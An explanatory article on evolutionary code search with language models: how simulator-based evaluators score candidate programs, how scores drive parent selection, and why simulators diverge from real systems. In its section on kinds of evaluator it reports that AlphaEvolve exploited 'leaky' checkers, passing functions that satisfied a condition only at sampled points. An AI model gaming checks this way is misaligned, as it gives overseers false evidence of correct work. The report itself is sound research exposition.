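# Simulator scores in evolutionary code search and whether they predict real-world performance

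## What is evolutionary code search, and what does a simulator do in it?

Evolutionary code search is a method for writing programs automatically. It repeatedly changes existing programs, scores the results and makes further changes to the programs that scored well. Researchers have applied it to open problems in mathematics, to the schedulers that assign jobs to machines in data centres, and to control programs for simulated robots. In current systems, a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code, usually proposes the changes. Another program scores the results. When a trial on the real system would take too long, cost too much or do damage, the scoring program contains a simulator, an executable model that predicts how the system would behave. The search then optimises predicted performance, and whether the resulting code also does well on the real system has to be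 tested separately.

### A cache as the example

A cache is a small, fast store that keeps copies of items users are likely to request again, such as web pages or images. When it is full, it must discard an item to make room for a new one. The simplest rule, first in, first out (FIFO), discards the item that has been there longest. Another common rule, least recently used (LRU), discards the item that has gone longest without a request. No rule is best everywhere. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 caching rules on 106 recordings of storage traffic, and none came first on even half of them. This is a reason to search for a rule that suits a particular cache.

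In this set-up, a human developer writes the code that records when each item arrived and when it was last requested, and the code that removes an item from the cache. The language model writes the function that scores each item, and the item with the lowest score is removed. The model may also choose which running statistics the function can use. One sample function takes the time since an item's last request, as a negative number, and multiplies it by six if the item is among the newest tenth in the cache. The score of a new item that nobody requests again therefore falls quickly, while an older item can go unrequested for longer before it is removed.

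Each such function is a *variant*, or candidate program. A *mutation* is a change that turns one variant into another, such as replacing the six with a three or adding a term that penalizes large items. The *workload* is the input a variant runs on, here a recorded trace of requests from a company such as Meta or Twitter. The *evaluator* is the code that runs the variant on the workload and returns its *fitness score*, the number (sometimes several) the search uses to compare variants.

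This evaluator contains a *simulator*, libCacheSim, which replays the trace against a model of a cache and counts the misses, or requests for items the cache does not hold. A variant's fitness score is how far its share of misses falls below FIFO's. During the search, each variant ran on the first million requests of a trace, and Dwivedula and colleagues then ran the winner on the whole trace. On one Twitter trace, with a very small cache, the evolved rule missed 35.4% of requests, compared with 73.4% for SIEVE, a strong human-designed rule.

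Both percentages come from simulation. *Deployment* would mean putting the function into a cache on real machines, where it would handle users' live requests instead of recorded ones.

### From genetic programming to language models

People searched for programs this way long before language models existed. In genetic programming, a computer repeatedly applies mutation and crossover (which combines parts of two programs) to a pool of programs. People had to write those operations by hand, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that they are hard to design well and may miss important features of the problem.

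Cache design shows how narrow such a search could be. *CACHEFORGE* (2026) describes an earlier project, IPV, that encoded every policy as a short vector of numbers governing where items enter the cache's ranking and how they move up. IPV then ran a genetic algorithm over these vectors. A later project considered only 1,024 vectors, few enough for a filtered exhaustive search, and improved processor speed only marginally. This kind of search can find the best vector but not a policy that no vector can express, such as one with a separate rule for treating new items differently from old ones.

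FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, replaced the handwritten operations with a language model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) gave the model earlier programs that had scored well, had it write a new version, ran that version, and kept it if it worked. After about a million samples, their results included a new construction for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points on a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the collection had 512 points, more than anyone had found before. FunSearch also produced new rules for online bin packing, the problem of placing items in containers as they arrive.

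AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at the same company, works on whole files and hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch worked on one function of ten to twenty lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its evaluations can also run for hours in parallel on specialised chips, whereas FunSearch's had to finish within about twenty minutes on one processor.

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code, but open versions soon followed. OpenEvolve implements AlphaEvolve's main ideas and is now widely used by researchers. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) uses it to evolve rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve to use fewer samples. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report that the system needed 150 samples to beat AlphaEvolve's solution to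 a circle-packing problem. The problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

The language model changed the search in two ways that matter for simulators. First, it widened the range of programs the search can reach. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts random character flips with the model's mutations, which follow the programming language's syntax and build on the parent program's logic and any advice from the user. Nobody has to list the permitted changes in advance. This makes the search more powerful, but the drawback is that free-form code can interact with a simulator in ways that a vector of numbers cannot.

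The other change is that each variant's evaluation can use more compute if a few hundred variants are enough. Novikov and colleagues say that evaluations on the order of 100 compute-hours per variant are feasible. Some searches that would once have needed a fast simulator can therefore run on real hardware, at least for an organisation with Google's resources.

### Why use a simulator at all?

Most groups do not have those resources, and for many systems even Google does not experiment on the live version. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Berkeley, introduced the name AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS) for this way of designing computer systems. It gives two reasons why ADRS mostly relies on simulators. A simulator can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system. The real system's code is also often too large for a language model to take in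 at once, while a simulator is compact enough for the model to read and edit.

The search for a cloud scheduler shows how much time and money a simulator can save. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called "spot" machines, at a steep discount but can take them back at any moment. A scheduler has to decide, minute by minute, whether to run a job on a spot machine, pay full price, or wait, and still meet the deadline. Dwivedula and colleagues evolved such a scheduler over 100 iterations and scored each variant on a 5% sample of 21,600 test cases, which meant 1,080 simulated jobs per variant and roughly 108,000 in total. The search took two and a half hours and cost $11 in language-model fees. Renting machines to run that many real jobs would be impractical, especially since most of the jobs would test schedulers that the search then discarded. Dwivedula and colleagues note that testing even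 one variant on a real system can take hours.

Safety is another reason to use a simulator, though the papers on computer systems discuss it less than one might expect. Early variants are often bad, and some crash. A crash in a simulator wastes one run, but a crash in a working data centre could leave other people's jobs unfinished, and a bad controller can break a physical robot.

A simulator also makes tests repeatable. A recorded trace gives every variant the same requests in the same order, so a difference between two scores comes from the code. If one variant runs on live traffic on Monday and another on Tuesday, the difference may come from the traffic instead. Two spot-machine schedulers can both run through the same recorded month of prices and interruptions, but comparing them over the same month in the actual market would take twice the jobs and twice the money.

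### Three kinds of evaluator

A simulator is one of several kinds of evaluator that can produce a fitness score, and people often conflate them when making claims about evolutionary code search. Novikov and colleagues used three kinds in a single paper, which makes the differences easy to see.

In mathematics, the evaluator can be an exact check. AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with as few individual multiplications as possible, and found one that uses 48 for complex-valued matrices. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs 49 when applied recursively. The evaluator rounded every entry in the proposed scheme to the nearest whole or half number before testing it, so that small numerical errors could not make an incorrect scheme appear correct. A scheme that passes is correct, so its multiplication count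 does not need to be confirmed in deployment.

Even mathematical checks can be inexact. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and saw it exploit "leaky" checkers, which tested a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator looks only at points on a grid, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass.

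A second kind of evaluator measures real performance directly. To speed up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training its Gemini models, Google ran each variant on the actual chips and used the running time as the score, so the score didn't depend on the accuracy of a simulated chip. The test inputs still might not resemble those the routine would later receive. Novikov and colleagues therefore collected input sizes from the routine's real users, searched on half of them and tested the winner on the other half.

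When a simulator predicts the score, both the workload and the system are substitutes for the real ones. In Google's search for a better rule for its data-centre scheduler, the evaluator replayed historical snapshots of jobs and machines through a simulator of the data centres. Only afterwards did Google put the winning rule into production and measure it there. A high score in such a search can mislead because future jobs differ from the recorded ones, real machines behave differently from the modelled ones, or both, so how well the score predicts real performance is an open question.

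Some searches run programs for real, but on a machine that imitates part of the target hardware. In a search over memory-management rules, Dwivedula and colleagues wanted to avoid tying up scarce machines that had a new type of slow memory. They instead used an ordinary two-processor machine and slowed down one processor's side, so that memory there responded about as slowly as the new type.

Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits automated search because its solutions are easy to verify by running the code on representative workloads and measuring the results. They count simulators among the reliable verifiers. The argument is strong for measurements on the real system, but for simulators it takes for granted much of what has to be shown, which is that simulator scores predict real performance. They also concede that building simulators for complex systems that are faithful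 and need little compute is "far from trivial".

### The right number and the right winner

A simulator can be wrong about how well a variant performs or about how variants rank against each other. The *simulation gap* is the difference between a variant's simulated and real performance. *Rank agreement* is how closely the simulator's ordering of variants matches their order on the real system. A small gap doesn't prove that the simulator ranks variants well, and a large gap doesn't prove that it ranks them badly, though people tend to assume both.

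A simulator can have a smaller average error than another and still rank the wrong cache rule first. In an example with invented numbers, rule A takes 11 milliseconds on average to answer a request on the real system and rule B takes 9.5, so B is better. One simulator leaves out 3 milliseconds of network delay that affect both rules equally. It predicts 8 for A and 6.5 for B, so it correctly ranks B first despite an average error of 3 milliseconds. A second simulator includes the network delay but leaves out the time the rule's own code takes to run, which is 3 milliseconds for A, an elaborate rule, and 0.5 for B. It predicts 8 for A and 9 for B, so it ranks A first, even though its average error is only 1.75 milliseconds.

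The arithmetic is general. Write each prediction as the true value plus an error. Then

predicted difference between A and B = true difference + (error for A − error for B).

When a simulator scores two candidates, its errors cancel in the comparison if they are equal, but otherwise they widen the difference between the scores, narrow it, or even reverse it if they differ enough in the wrong direction. The simulator's error can therefore change which candidate is chosen only if it varies between candidates. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from the statistical literature on choosing among simulated alternatives and applies it to ADRS.

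The rule's running time is a realistic example of an error that does. In tests by Dwivedula and colleagues, the evolved cache rules took on average 13.4 times as long to execute as FIFO, while SIEVE took 1.1 times as long. A score based only on misses leaves out this difference. However, their search stopped any variant that needed more than 100 seconds to process its million requests, which is a crude way to account for running time.

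A simulator's accuracy also depends on the workload. Hwang and colleagues altered a simulator of the computers that run language models and used it to assemble 29 pairs of test problems. The two problems in each pair have the same candidate designs, the same flaw and the same recommendation from the flawed simulator, but different workloads. The original simulator agrees with that recommendation on one workload and recommends a different design on the other. So it makes little sense to call a simulator accurate or inaccurate without naming the designs being compared and the workload.

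The search relies mostly on the order of the scores, because it builds new variants mainly from those that score well. A company that already runs a working cache also needs to know how much better a new variant is than its current rule. Replacing the rule takes engineering time and carries some risk, and even the variant that is truly best of several hundred may improve on it too little to justify the change.

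## How does a simulator score decide which code variants survive?

In evolutionary code search, a variant survives as long as the search keeps using it, either as the program the language model changes next or as an example the model reads alongside that program. The fitness score influences both uses. AlphaEvolve is a good example because Novikov and colleagues published its six-line main loop, and the open systems work in much the same way.

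### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Before the search starts, the user provides a complete program, marks the parts that the language model may change, and writes the evaluator. The starting program can be as simple as a function that always returns the same constant. Higher scores are better by convention, so a cache designer would have the evaluator return the hit rate instead of the miss rate. The rest of AlphaEvolve receives only the evaluator's output, so it handles a simulated hit rate the same way as a measured one.

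Each cycle begins with a database of scored programs. AlphaEvolve draws one of them, the *parent*, to improve, and a few others as inspiration. It then assembles a prompt, the text given to the language model, from the code of these programs, their scores, instructions, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the code trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier program that labelled 79.6% of images correctly, followed by the parent, which labelled 86.2% correctly, and an instruction to suggest a new idea for improving the parent.

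The model outputs edits, each of which contains a passage of the parent's code and the text that should replace it. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to make a child program, runs the evaluator on the child, and adds the child and its scores to the database, where a later cycle may pick it as a parent. Many cycles run at once, so one slow simulation does not stop the others. But a good variant cannot become a parent until it has a score, so when evaluation is slow, fewer improvements can build on one another in the same time.

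Building on earlier programs seems to help. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time, and that version did worse on both mathematical tasks they tried. The comparison doesn't test any particular way of choosing among earlier programs.

### From scores to parents

Novikov and colleagues do not give AlphaEvolve's exact rule for drawing parents, but the open systems' rules are public. In one of ShinkaEvolve's rules, Lange and colleagues rank the programs by fitness, with rank 1 for the best, and set

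probability of choosing program i = r_i^(−α) / Σ_j r_j^(−α)

where r_i is the rank of program i and the sum runs over all the programs. The number α controls how strongly the search favours the leaders. At α = 0 every program has the same chance, and as α grows the search approaches hill climbing, which always builds on the current best. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, use the same formula with α = 1 when their system refines good programs. With ten programs, the best then has a 34% chance of becoming the parent, the second-best 17% and the last 3%.

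This formula uses only the order of the scores, so an error that all variants share does not affect selection. If a simulator wrongly swaps the top two variants, the better one becomes the parent in 17% of draws instead of 34%, which slows progress from that variant but does not end it. A hill climber would never build on the better variant.

ShinkaEvolve's other main rule uses the size of the scores. It gives each program a weight,

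w_i = σ(λ(F_i − median F)) × 1/(1 + N_i)

where F_i is the program's fitness, N_i is the number of children it already has, λ sets the selection pressure, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the weight. A program with the median score and no children has a weight of 0.5. A leader whose first factor is 0.9 but which already has four children has a weight of only 0.18, so the search is more likely to try the median program.

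Under this rule, a simulator can distort the search even when it ranks every variant correctly. Suppose two variants have equally many children and score equally far above and below the median, giving them first factors of 0.9 and 0.1. The higher-scoring variant is nine times as likely as the other to become a parent. If the simulator doubled every difference between scores, it would be 81 times as likely, and the search would explore alternatives far less.

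The search needs to keep variants other than the top scorer because a change that eventually helps may not raise the score at first. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a longer sequel to the first ADRS paper, describes such a case. The task was to spread the sub-networks of a large language model over several chips so that no chip had too much work, and to compute the assignment quickly. One variant assigned the sub-networks in a zigzag, from the first chip to the last and back again. This brought no immediate gain and sometimes worsened the balance, so a search that kept only its top scorer could easily have discarded it. The zigzag helped only when later variants used it at several stages of the assignment. The final program took 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for a company's unpublished version that balanced the load equally well.

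AlphaEvolve protects such variants by combining two older methods. One divides the programs into *island populations*, groups that evolve separately and occasionally copy programs to one another. ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve also use islands, but do not copy an island's best program to other islands, so that one program does not take over all of them.

The other method is *MAP-Elites*. As Assumpção and colleagues explain it, the user chooses features that describe a program, such as its length or running time, and the archive divides the range of possible feature values into cells. Each cell keeps only its fittest program, so a new variant only has to beat the program in its own cell. In a cache search with cells for different running times, a quick, simple rule could survive even though a slow, elaborate one misses fewer requests. That would be useful if the simulator didn't count the time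 a rule takes to run, because the quick rule would still be available to test on a real machine.

### The score as part of the prompt

The score also affects the prompt that the language model reads. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve print the scores next to the code. FunSearch lists earlier programs from worse to better and prompts the model to continue the progression, so the order shows which programs scored higher even without the numbers.

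A simulator's error can therefore bias the search in two ways. Suppose again that a cache simulator ignores a rule's running time. Elaborate rules then become parents more often than they should, and the model's input also shows, cycle after cycle, that elaborate rules score well. The model will probably propose more elaborate rules as a result, even when the search draws a simple parent.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts from three methods on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated task in which a program has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The methods are FunSearch; EoH, which asks for several kinds of change; and EvoEngineer, which also gives the model statistics from the landing attempts, descriptions of failures and hints about the task. With about 45 language model calls each, the methods reached average rewards of 66.6 for EvoEngineer, 9.1 for FunSearch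 and 6.2 for EoH. Guo and colleagues credit EvoEngineer's richer feedback, which is plausible, but the results varied widely over five runs (EvoEngineer's standard deviation was 56.1), and the hints alone may explain part of the gain.

Some systems also use the score to guide how new variants are written. ShinkaEvolve periodically has a language model summarise which strategies have worked and adds its recommendations to later prompts. It also chooses among several language models according to how much their past changes raised the score. A misleading simulator could therefore affect both the advice in the prompt and the choice of model.

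### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Many variants are so bad that fully evaluating them would waste time. AlphaEvolve therefore offers an *evaluation cascade*, a series of increasingly difficult tests. A variant reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. Suppose a quick simulation takes one minute and a full one takes ten. Running the full simulation on 500 variants takes 5,000 minutes. If all 500 go through the quick simulation first and 400 are eliminated, the total falls to 1,500 minutes.

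However, the quick test can eliminate good variants. A cache rule that needs a long history before it performs well may score poorly on the first 100,000 requests and never be tested on the full trace. Later stages can't restore a variant that the first stage has removed, however accurate they are, so the first stage must reliably identify which variants are hopeless, even if it can't identify the best one.

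GEPA, another open system, has a two-stage version. According to Cheng and colleagues, a new program must improve on a small batch of test cases before GEPA runs the full set. A more ambitious cascade would move from rough cost formulas to slower, more faithful simulators. *Let the Barbarians In*, the Berkeley team's shorter account of the same work for the operating-systems society SIGOPS, lists this as an open challenge.

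### Averages and random seeds

Many simulators include chance events, so the same program can get different results on different runs. In Lunar Lander each landing attempt, or *episode*, starts under slightly different conditions. Guo and colleagues use the average over K episodes as the fitness score:

f(π) = (1/K) × Σ_k Σ_t R(s_t^(k), π(s_t^(k)))

Here π is the control program, s_t^(k) is the state of the spacecraft at step t of episode k, and R is the reward for what the program does in that state. The inner sum adds up the rewards in one episode, and the outer sum combines all K episodes. A landing adds 100 to 140 points, a crash subtracts 100, and burning fuel subtracts a small amount.

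Guo and colleagues set K to 10, so chance strongly affects which program scores higher. For example, a search might count landings to compare a program that lands 60% of the time with one that lands 70% of the time. With ten independent episodes each, the worse program lands more often in 24% of comparisons and ties in another 17%. With 100 episodes each, it lands more often in only about 6%, but the simulations take ten times as much compute. The random error in an average of independent episodes shrinks with the square root of K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

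A cheaper remedy is to reuse the same *random seeds*, the numbers that fix a simulator's chance events. Every variant then faces the same ten starting conditions. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of two variants' episode rewards and ρ is the correlation between them, then

variance of the difference in scores = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / K

When the same conditions are hard for both variants, ρ is positive and the comparison becomes less noisy. But with fixed seeds, the search can adapt to those ten episodes in particular. Fresh seeds prevent that but give every new variant another chance at a lucky score, and the top score among hundreds will often be partly due to luck.

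Averaging runs suits some tasks but not others. When AlphaEvolve searched for matrix-multiplication schemes, the evaluator ran each program with several seeds and recorded the fewest multiplications any run achieved, along with the share of runs that achieved it. Scoring by the best run makes sense there because one correct scheme is enough. It would be a bad way to score a lander, because a program that landed once and crashed nine times could score as well as one that landed every time.

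Even for the lander, average reward and the share of successful landings can rank controllers differently. Guo and colleagues gave EvoEngineer a larger budget of about 200 language-model calls and compared its best program with a neural network trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method. The network had the higher average reward, 214 against 143.6, but the evolved program landed successfully more often, 70% of the time against 60%, so someone who mainly wants the spacecraft to land would choose the evolved program. The difference in success rates is weak evidence, though, since it amounts to a single landing if those rates also come from ten episodes.

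### Penalties and hard constraints

Most systems have to meet several requirements at once, and the evaluator can enforce each one through a penalty or a hard constraint. A penalty lowers the score of a variant that violates the requirement, which the variant can make up for by doing well elsewhere, while a hard constraint disqualifies the variant regardless.

When Cheng and colleagues searched for a way to schedule jobs on cheap, interruptible cloud machines, they accepted a variant only if every job met its deadline. If they had instead subtracted a fixed amount from the score for each late job, a variant with late jobs could have outranked one with none, provided its extra savings outweighed the penalties.

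The weights matter just as much when an evaluator adds up two desirable qualities. Cheng and colleagues also searched for a way to reorder database tables so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work, and scored each variant as

0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 / (1 + runtime)

This is not the equally weighted average that the paper describes. If runtime is in seconds, cutting it from ten seconds to five adds as much to the score as raising the hit rate by 0.4 percentage points. Even so, the winning program had about the same hit rate as the published method and ran about three times as fast. A measure with a small weight can still decide between variants that are nearly equal on the main measure.

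Hard constraints can make all failures look alike. CodeEvolve gives a program that fails to run a fitness of zero. A scheduler that missed one deadline in a thousand would be much closer to a solution than one that crashed immediately, but if both scored zero, the search could not rank the first above the second by score. CodeEvolve partly addresses this by keeping error logs and using them in later prompts. In the search for a scheduler that could move jobs between cloud regions, several early variants cut costs so aggressively that they missed deadlines. Cheng and colleagues report that these failures guided the search towards more cautious designs.

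The safest way to enforce a constraint is to make it impossible for any variant to break. In Google's data-centre search, the evolved function only ranked machines that the scheduler had already confirmed could run the job. Even a bad function that wasted capacity could not send a job to a machine without enough memory.

### A formula that changes the winner

The scoring formula can decide which variant wins even when the simulator makes no errors. Suppose the evaluator runs two cache rules, A and B, on two recorded traces and compares them with FIFO (first in, first out). The numbers are invented. The miss ratio is the share of requests for data that isn't in the cache, so lower is better.

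| Rule | Miss ratio, trace 1 | Miss ratio, trace 2 | Mean miss ratio | Mean relative reduction from FIFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.350 | – |
| A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.325 | 5% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.330 | 10% |

Rule A cuts misses by 10% on the first trace and 0% on the second, an average of 5%. Rule B cuts them by 0% on the first and 20% on the second, an average of 10%. B therefore has the better mean relative reduction, but A has the better mean miss ratio. If these are the two best programs in the database and the search draws parents by rank with α = 1, whichever the score ranks first becomes a parent twice as often as the other.

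The right formula depends on the operator's goal. If every miss causes the same delay, such as one slow disk read, the operator should count total misses, so the lengths of the traces matter. A saves 5 misses per 100 requests on trace 1 and B saves 4 per 100 on trace 2, so B saves more in total if trace 2 has more than 1.25 times as many requests as trace 1. Relative reduction suits an operator who wants each workload to improve in proportion to its own baseline, but it can give very small savings a high score. For example, a fall in miss rate from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as a 50% reduction, although it helps only one request in a hundred.

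A search can postpone choosing between A and B by scoring the two traces separately. GEPA draws its parents from a *Pareto frontier*. A program is on the frontier if no other program does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. A and B would both be on it, and a later variant might combine their strengths. AlphaEvolve can also optimise several scores at once, and Novikov and colleagues say that this often improves results even on the one score the user cares about, perhaps because the prompts then contain more varied programs. Their published ablations, which remove one component at a time, do not test this claim. Someone must still eventually choose between A and B, unless the operator can run a different rule on each workload.

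### Which edits raise the score?

A search can raise its score by finding a new algorithm or by adjusting a few numbers in an old one, and the score alone can't be used to tell which happened. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines this using records of 121 runs from four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems, with five language models and 100 iterations per run. None of the tasks used a simulator of a deployed system, so the proportions of new algorithms and numerical adjustments may be different for caches or schedulers.

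A language model sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine overlapping types. The most common type was tuning, which changes numerical settings such as the six in the sample cache rule, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library, 1.61 times as high for edits that made the code more efficient, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm.

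The figure for libraries is the least reliable of the three. It rests on only 104 edits, and when a human checked 200 of the model's labels, this was the one category where the model's labelling failed. About two-thirds of all edits had more than one label. Edits that added a library often changed the algorithm too, so the odds don't separate the effects of the two changes.

A separate experiment gives better evidence about tuning because it changed the programs and reran them. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure fixed, and used a standard optimisation method to try 24 combinations of their numerical settings. This improved 22 of the programs. For 15 of the 36, they also compared the tuned score with the best score the original run eventually reached, and tuning alone matched or beat it in 13 cases. On these tasks, tuning an earlier program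 could achieve much of what the later part of a run did, with little computation.

The runs were also wasteful in other ways. About 30% of the lines a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The winning program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most evaluations went to branches that contributed no code to the winner. When Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the same prompts that had led to 36 of the record-setting programs, the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. That figure is hard to interpret because the prompt already contained the parent's code, and the parent may have scored nearly as well.

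The tuning result suggests that, in a search that relies on a simulator, tuning a promising program from the middle of the run is a useful check that takes little compute compared with generating hundreds more variants first. The tuned values will fit whatever the simulator computes, including its mistakes. For example, if a cache simulator gives every miss the same penalty, tuning will find the best settings for a cache in which that is true.

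## How do simulators differ from the systems they model?

A search tunes code to the simulator, so the code will perform worse on the real system than in simulation wherever the simulator differs in the code's favour. Some differences are deliberate, because a simulator that modelled everything would be too slow to score hundreds of variants. Others are mistakes, which developers may not notice until they have a working system to compare against.

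Engineers at Stanford used several simulators over about six years to design FLASH, a computer whose processors share one memory. In 2000, Gibson, Kunz and colleagues compared those simulators with the finished hardware in *FLASH vs. (Simulated) FLASH*. On four processors, one simulator's predicted running time was 7% too low for an ocean model, 39% too low for a sorting program and 53% too high for a matrix program, so no single correction factor could have corrected all three predictions. The hardware is long obsolete, but current simulators have many of the same kinds of fault.

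### Missing mechanisms

A processor keeps a small table, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), of where it recently found data in memory. In FLASH the table had 64 entries, and each miss took at least 65 processor cycles to handle. One of the simulators had no TLB, and neither did the simulator used in the original studies of the test programs. Those studies recommended splitting a Fourier transform into blocks that fit the processor's data cache. On the real machine, with a million data points, blocks of that size caused a TLB miss on every write during one phase of the program. Choosing the block size to suit the TLB made the program 14% faster on one processor and 16% faster on four. People chose the original block size, but an automatic search scored by the same simulator would probably have chosen a similar one.

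The simulator without a TLB also lacked an operating system, which on a real machine determines where in memory a program's data goes, so the simulator had to place the data itself. It placed the sorting program's data better than the real operating system did and predicted a good speedup on 16 processors, but the real hardware ran the program only 5.3 times as fast as on one. It placed the ocean model's data much worse on one processor, and predicted about three times as many cache misses as a simulator that ran the operating system.

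Developers of newer simulators often document what their simulators leave out. Hwang and colleagues collected examples from ten simulators' papers. APEX, which simulates the serving of language models, omits the step that splits text into the units a model reads. FireSim, which simulates whole computers, has working storage with unrealistic response times. A variant that saved processor time by reading more from disk could therefore look better in FireSim than it is. SimGrid, a simulator of distributed computing, omits TCP slow start, the period when a new connection sends little data and gradually speeds up. Short transfers can spend most of their time in that period, so SimGrid is likely to favour variants that open many short connections.

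### Costs that are too simple

A simulator can include a mechanism and still get its timing wrong. Two of the FLASH simulators modeled a TLB, but they had a miss taking 25 and 35 cycles, when it took 65 on the hardware. The processor needed only 14 instructions to handle a miss, and the simulators left out most of the delay around those instructions.

The simpler of these two also let every instruction finish in one cycle unless it had to wait for memory. This made the sorting program, which multiplies and divides a lot, appear to run in 71% of its real time. When Gibson and colleagues added 5 cycles for each multiplication and 19 for each division, the prediction rose to 102%. A search that used the uncorrected simulator would not have favored code that avoids division.

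Network simulators often simplify how much transfers slow down when they share a link. According to Hwang and colleagues, ASTRA-sim 2.0, a simulator of large machines for training AI models, has a fast mode that ignores congestion, and FlexFlow assumes that every transfer gets the link's full bandwidth. Under either assumption, the simulator does not penalize a variant for starting all its transfers at once instead of staggering them.

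When a server processes several conversations together, Vidur, another simulator of language-model serving, replaces their individual lengths with the total amount of stored text the chip has to read. Eight conversations of 1,000 tokens (the units of text) have the same total as one of 7,300 and seven of 100. The chip may process these two batches at different speeds, but a variant's score would not reflect any speed gained by grouping conversations of similar length.

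Sometimes a simplification removes what a search is trying to improve. GenZ, which predicts how fast hardware will run a language model, omits load imbalance between the model's sub-networks. Cheng and colleagues searched for a rule to reduce that imbalance. Nearly all such rules would score the same in a simulator where every sub-network carries the same load.

### Wrong settings and bugs

The FLASH processor could execute several instructions at once, but the simple simulated processor executed them one at a time. To compensate, the engineers ran the simulated processor faster than the real one's 150 MHz. At 225 MHz, its predictions for two of the four programs came within 5% of the hardware. At 300 MHz, it requested data from memory so often that it created congestion the real machine did not have, and it badly underestimated how well the Fourier transform would run on 16 processors. The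 engineers could pick the right speed only because they had the hardware or already knew roughly how many instructions the real processor would execute at once.

A wrong setting can also hide another error. At 150 MHz, the simulator's predictions for the sorting program and the ocean model were close to the real times, but only because the slow clock offset the instructions that finished too quickly. *Sim-FA* (2026) describes a similar problem in formula-based models of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The predictions can look accurate even when the formulas severely underestimate how often a program reads from memory. The error hardly shows near the well-balanced designs of real products, but it can become apparent when designers compare many candidates. This is a particular concern for evolutionary search, which may score hundreds of unusual variants after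 developers have checked the simulator on a few ordinary ones.

Changing a simulator's settings doesn't fix a wrong structure. Researchers typically updated GPGPU-Sim, a widely used GPU simulator, for newer chips by changing its settings but not its code. *Exploring Modern GPU Memory System Design Challenges through Accurate Modeling* (2018) replaced the simulator's memory model, and the new first-level cache design removed a major source of contention. Under the old model, a code variant could have scored well by relieving contention that newer chips no longer had.

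Simulators also differ from real systems because of bugs. In the most detailed of the FLASH processor models, one instruction could stall the simulated processor for about a million cycles, until a timer interrupted it and it resumed. Nobody noticed for months, because the programs still gave the right answers and a million cycles was a small part of each run. Another bug let some instructions through too quickly, and a separate research group found it only because they were visualizing the processor's activity.

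The detailed model was no more accurate than the simple one and took four to five times as long to run. Even after the engineers had corrected its settings, the detailed model predicted that the test programs would run 20–30% faster than they did on the hardware. The simple model would have been the better choice for a search, since it could score more variants in the same time.

### The wrong workload, and traces that cannot react

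Even an error-free simulator would give misleading scores on an unrepresentative workload. *Sim-FA* criticises some GPU studies for testing on unoptimised programs. If a new chip design mainly removes waste that a competent programmer would already have removed, its gains will be much smaller on the programs people actually run.

The workload also determines which simulator errors matter. Gibson and colleagues tried a simpler memory simulator that modelled only some kinds of congestion. It gave similar results to the detailed one on programs that did not overload any part of the machine. They then put all the sorting program's data in one processor's memory, so every other processor had to fetch it from there. In this case, the simpler simulator overestimated the speedup on 16 processors by 31%.

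This test also shows how a small error can change a decision. On the hardware, the speedup fell from about 3.6 with 8 processors to 3.3 with 16. The detailed simulator, with its settings corrected, predicted 3.54 and 3.56. Its error was modest by the standards of the field, and it correctly predicted that the program would run poorly with either number of processors. But someone using it to choose between them would have seen a tie or a slight advantage for 16, when 8 was faster.

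Another problem with recorded traces is that their requests do not depend on what the variant does. Hwang and colleagues give the example of BookSim2, a simulator of the networks inside chips, which does not reproduce the traffic of a full system when it replays a trace. Suppose a processor sends a request, waits 100 nanoseconds for the answer and immediately sends the next. The trace then contains one request every 100 nanoseconds. If a new network answered in 50 nanoseconds, the real processor would send requests twice as often, but the replay would keep the old rate and understate the load. If the network took 200 nanoseconds, the real processor would slow down, but the replay would overstate the load, and its requests could pile up in a queue that never clears.

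A website's visitors will mostly request the same pages whichever cache rule the site uses, so a recorded trace is a reasonable test of cache misses. Recorded prices are a worse test of a scheduler that rents spare cloud machines. One customer renting ten machines will hardly affect the market, but if a cloud company gave the same scheduler to all its customers, that might change both the prices and how often the company took machines back.

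### When does an error change the winner?

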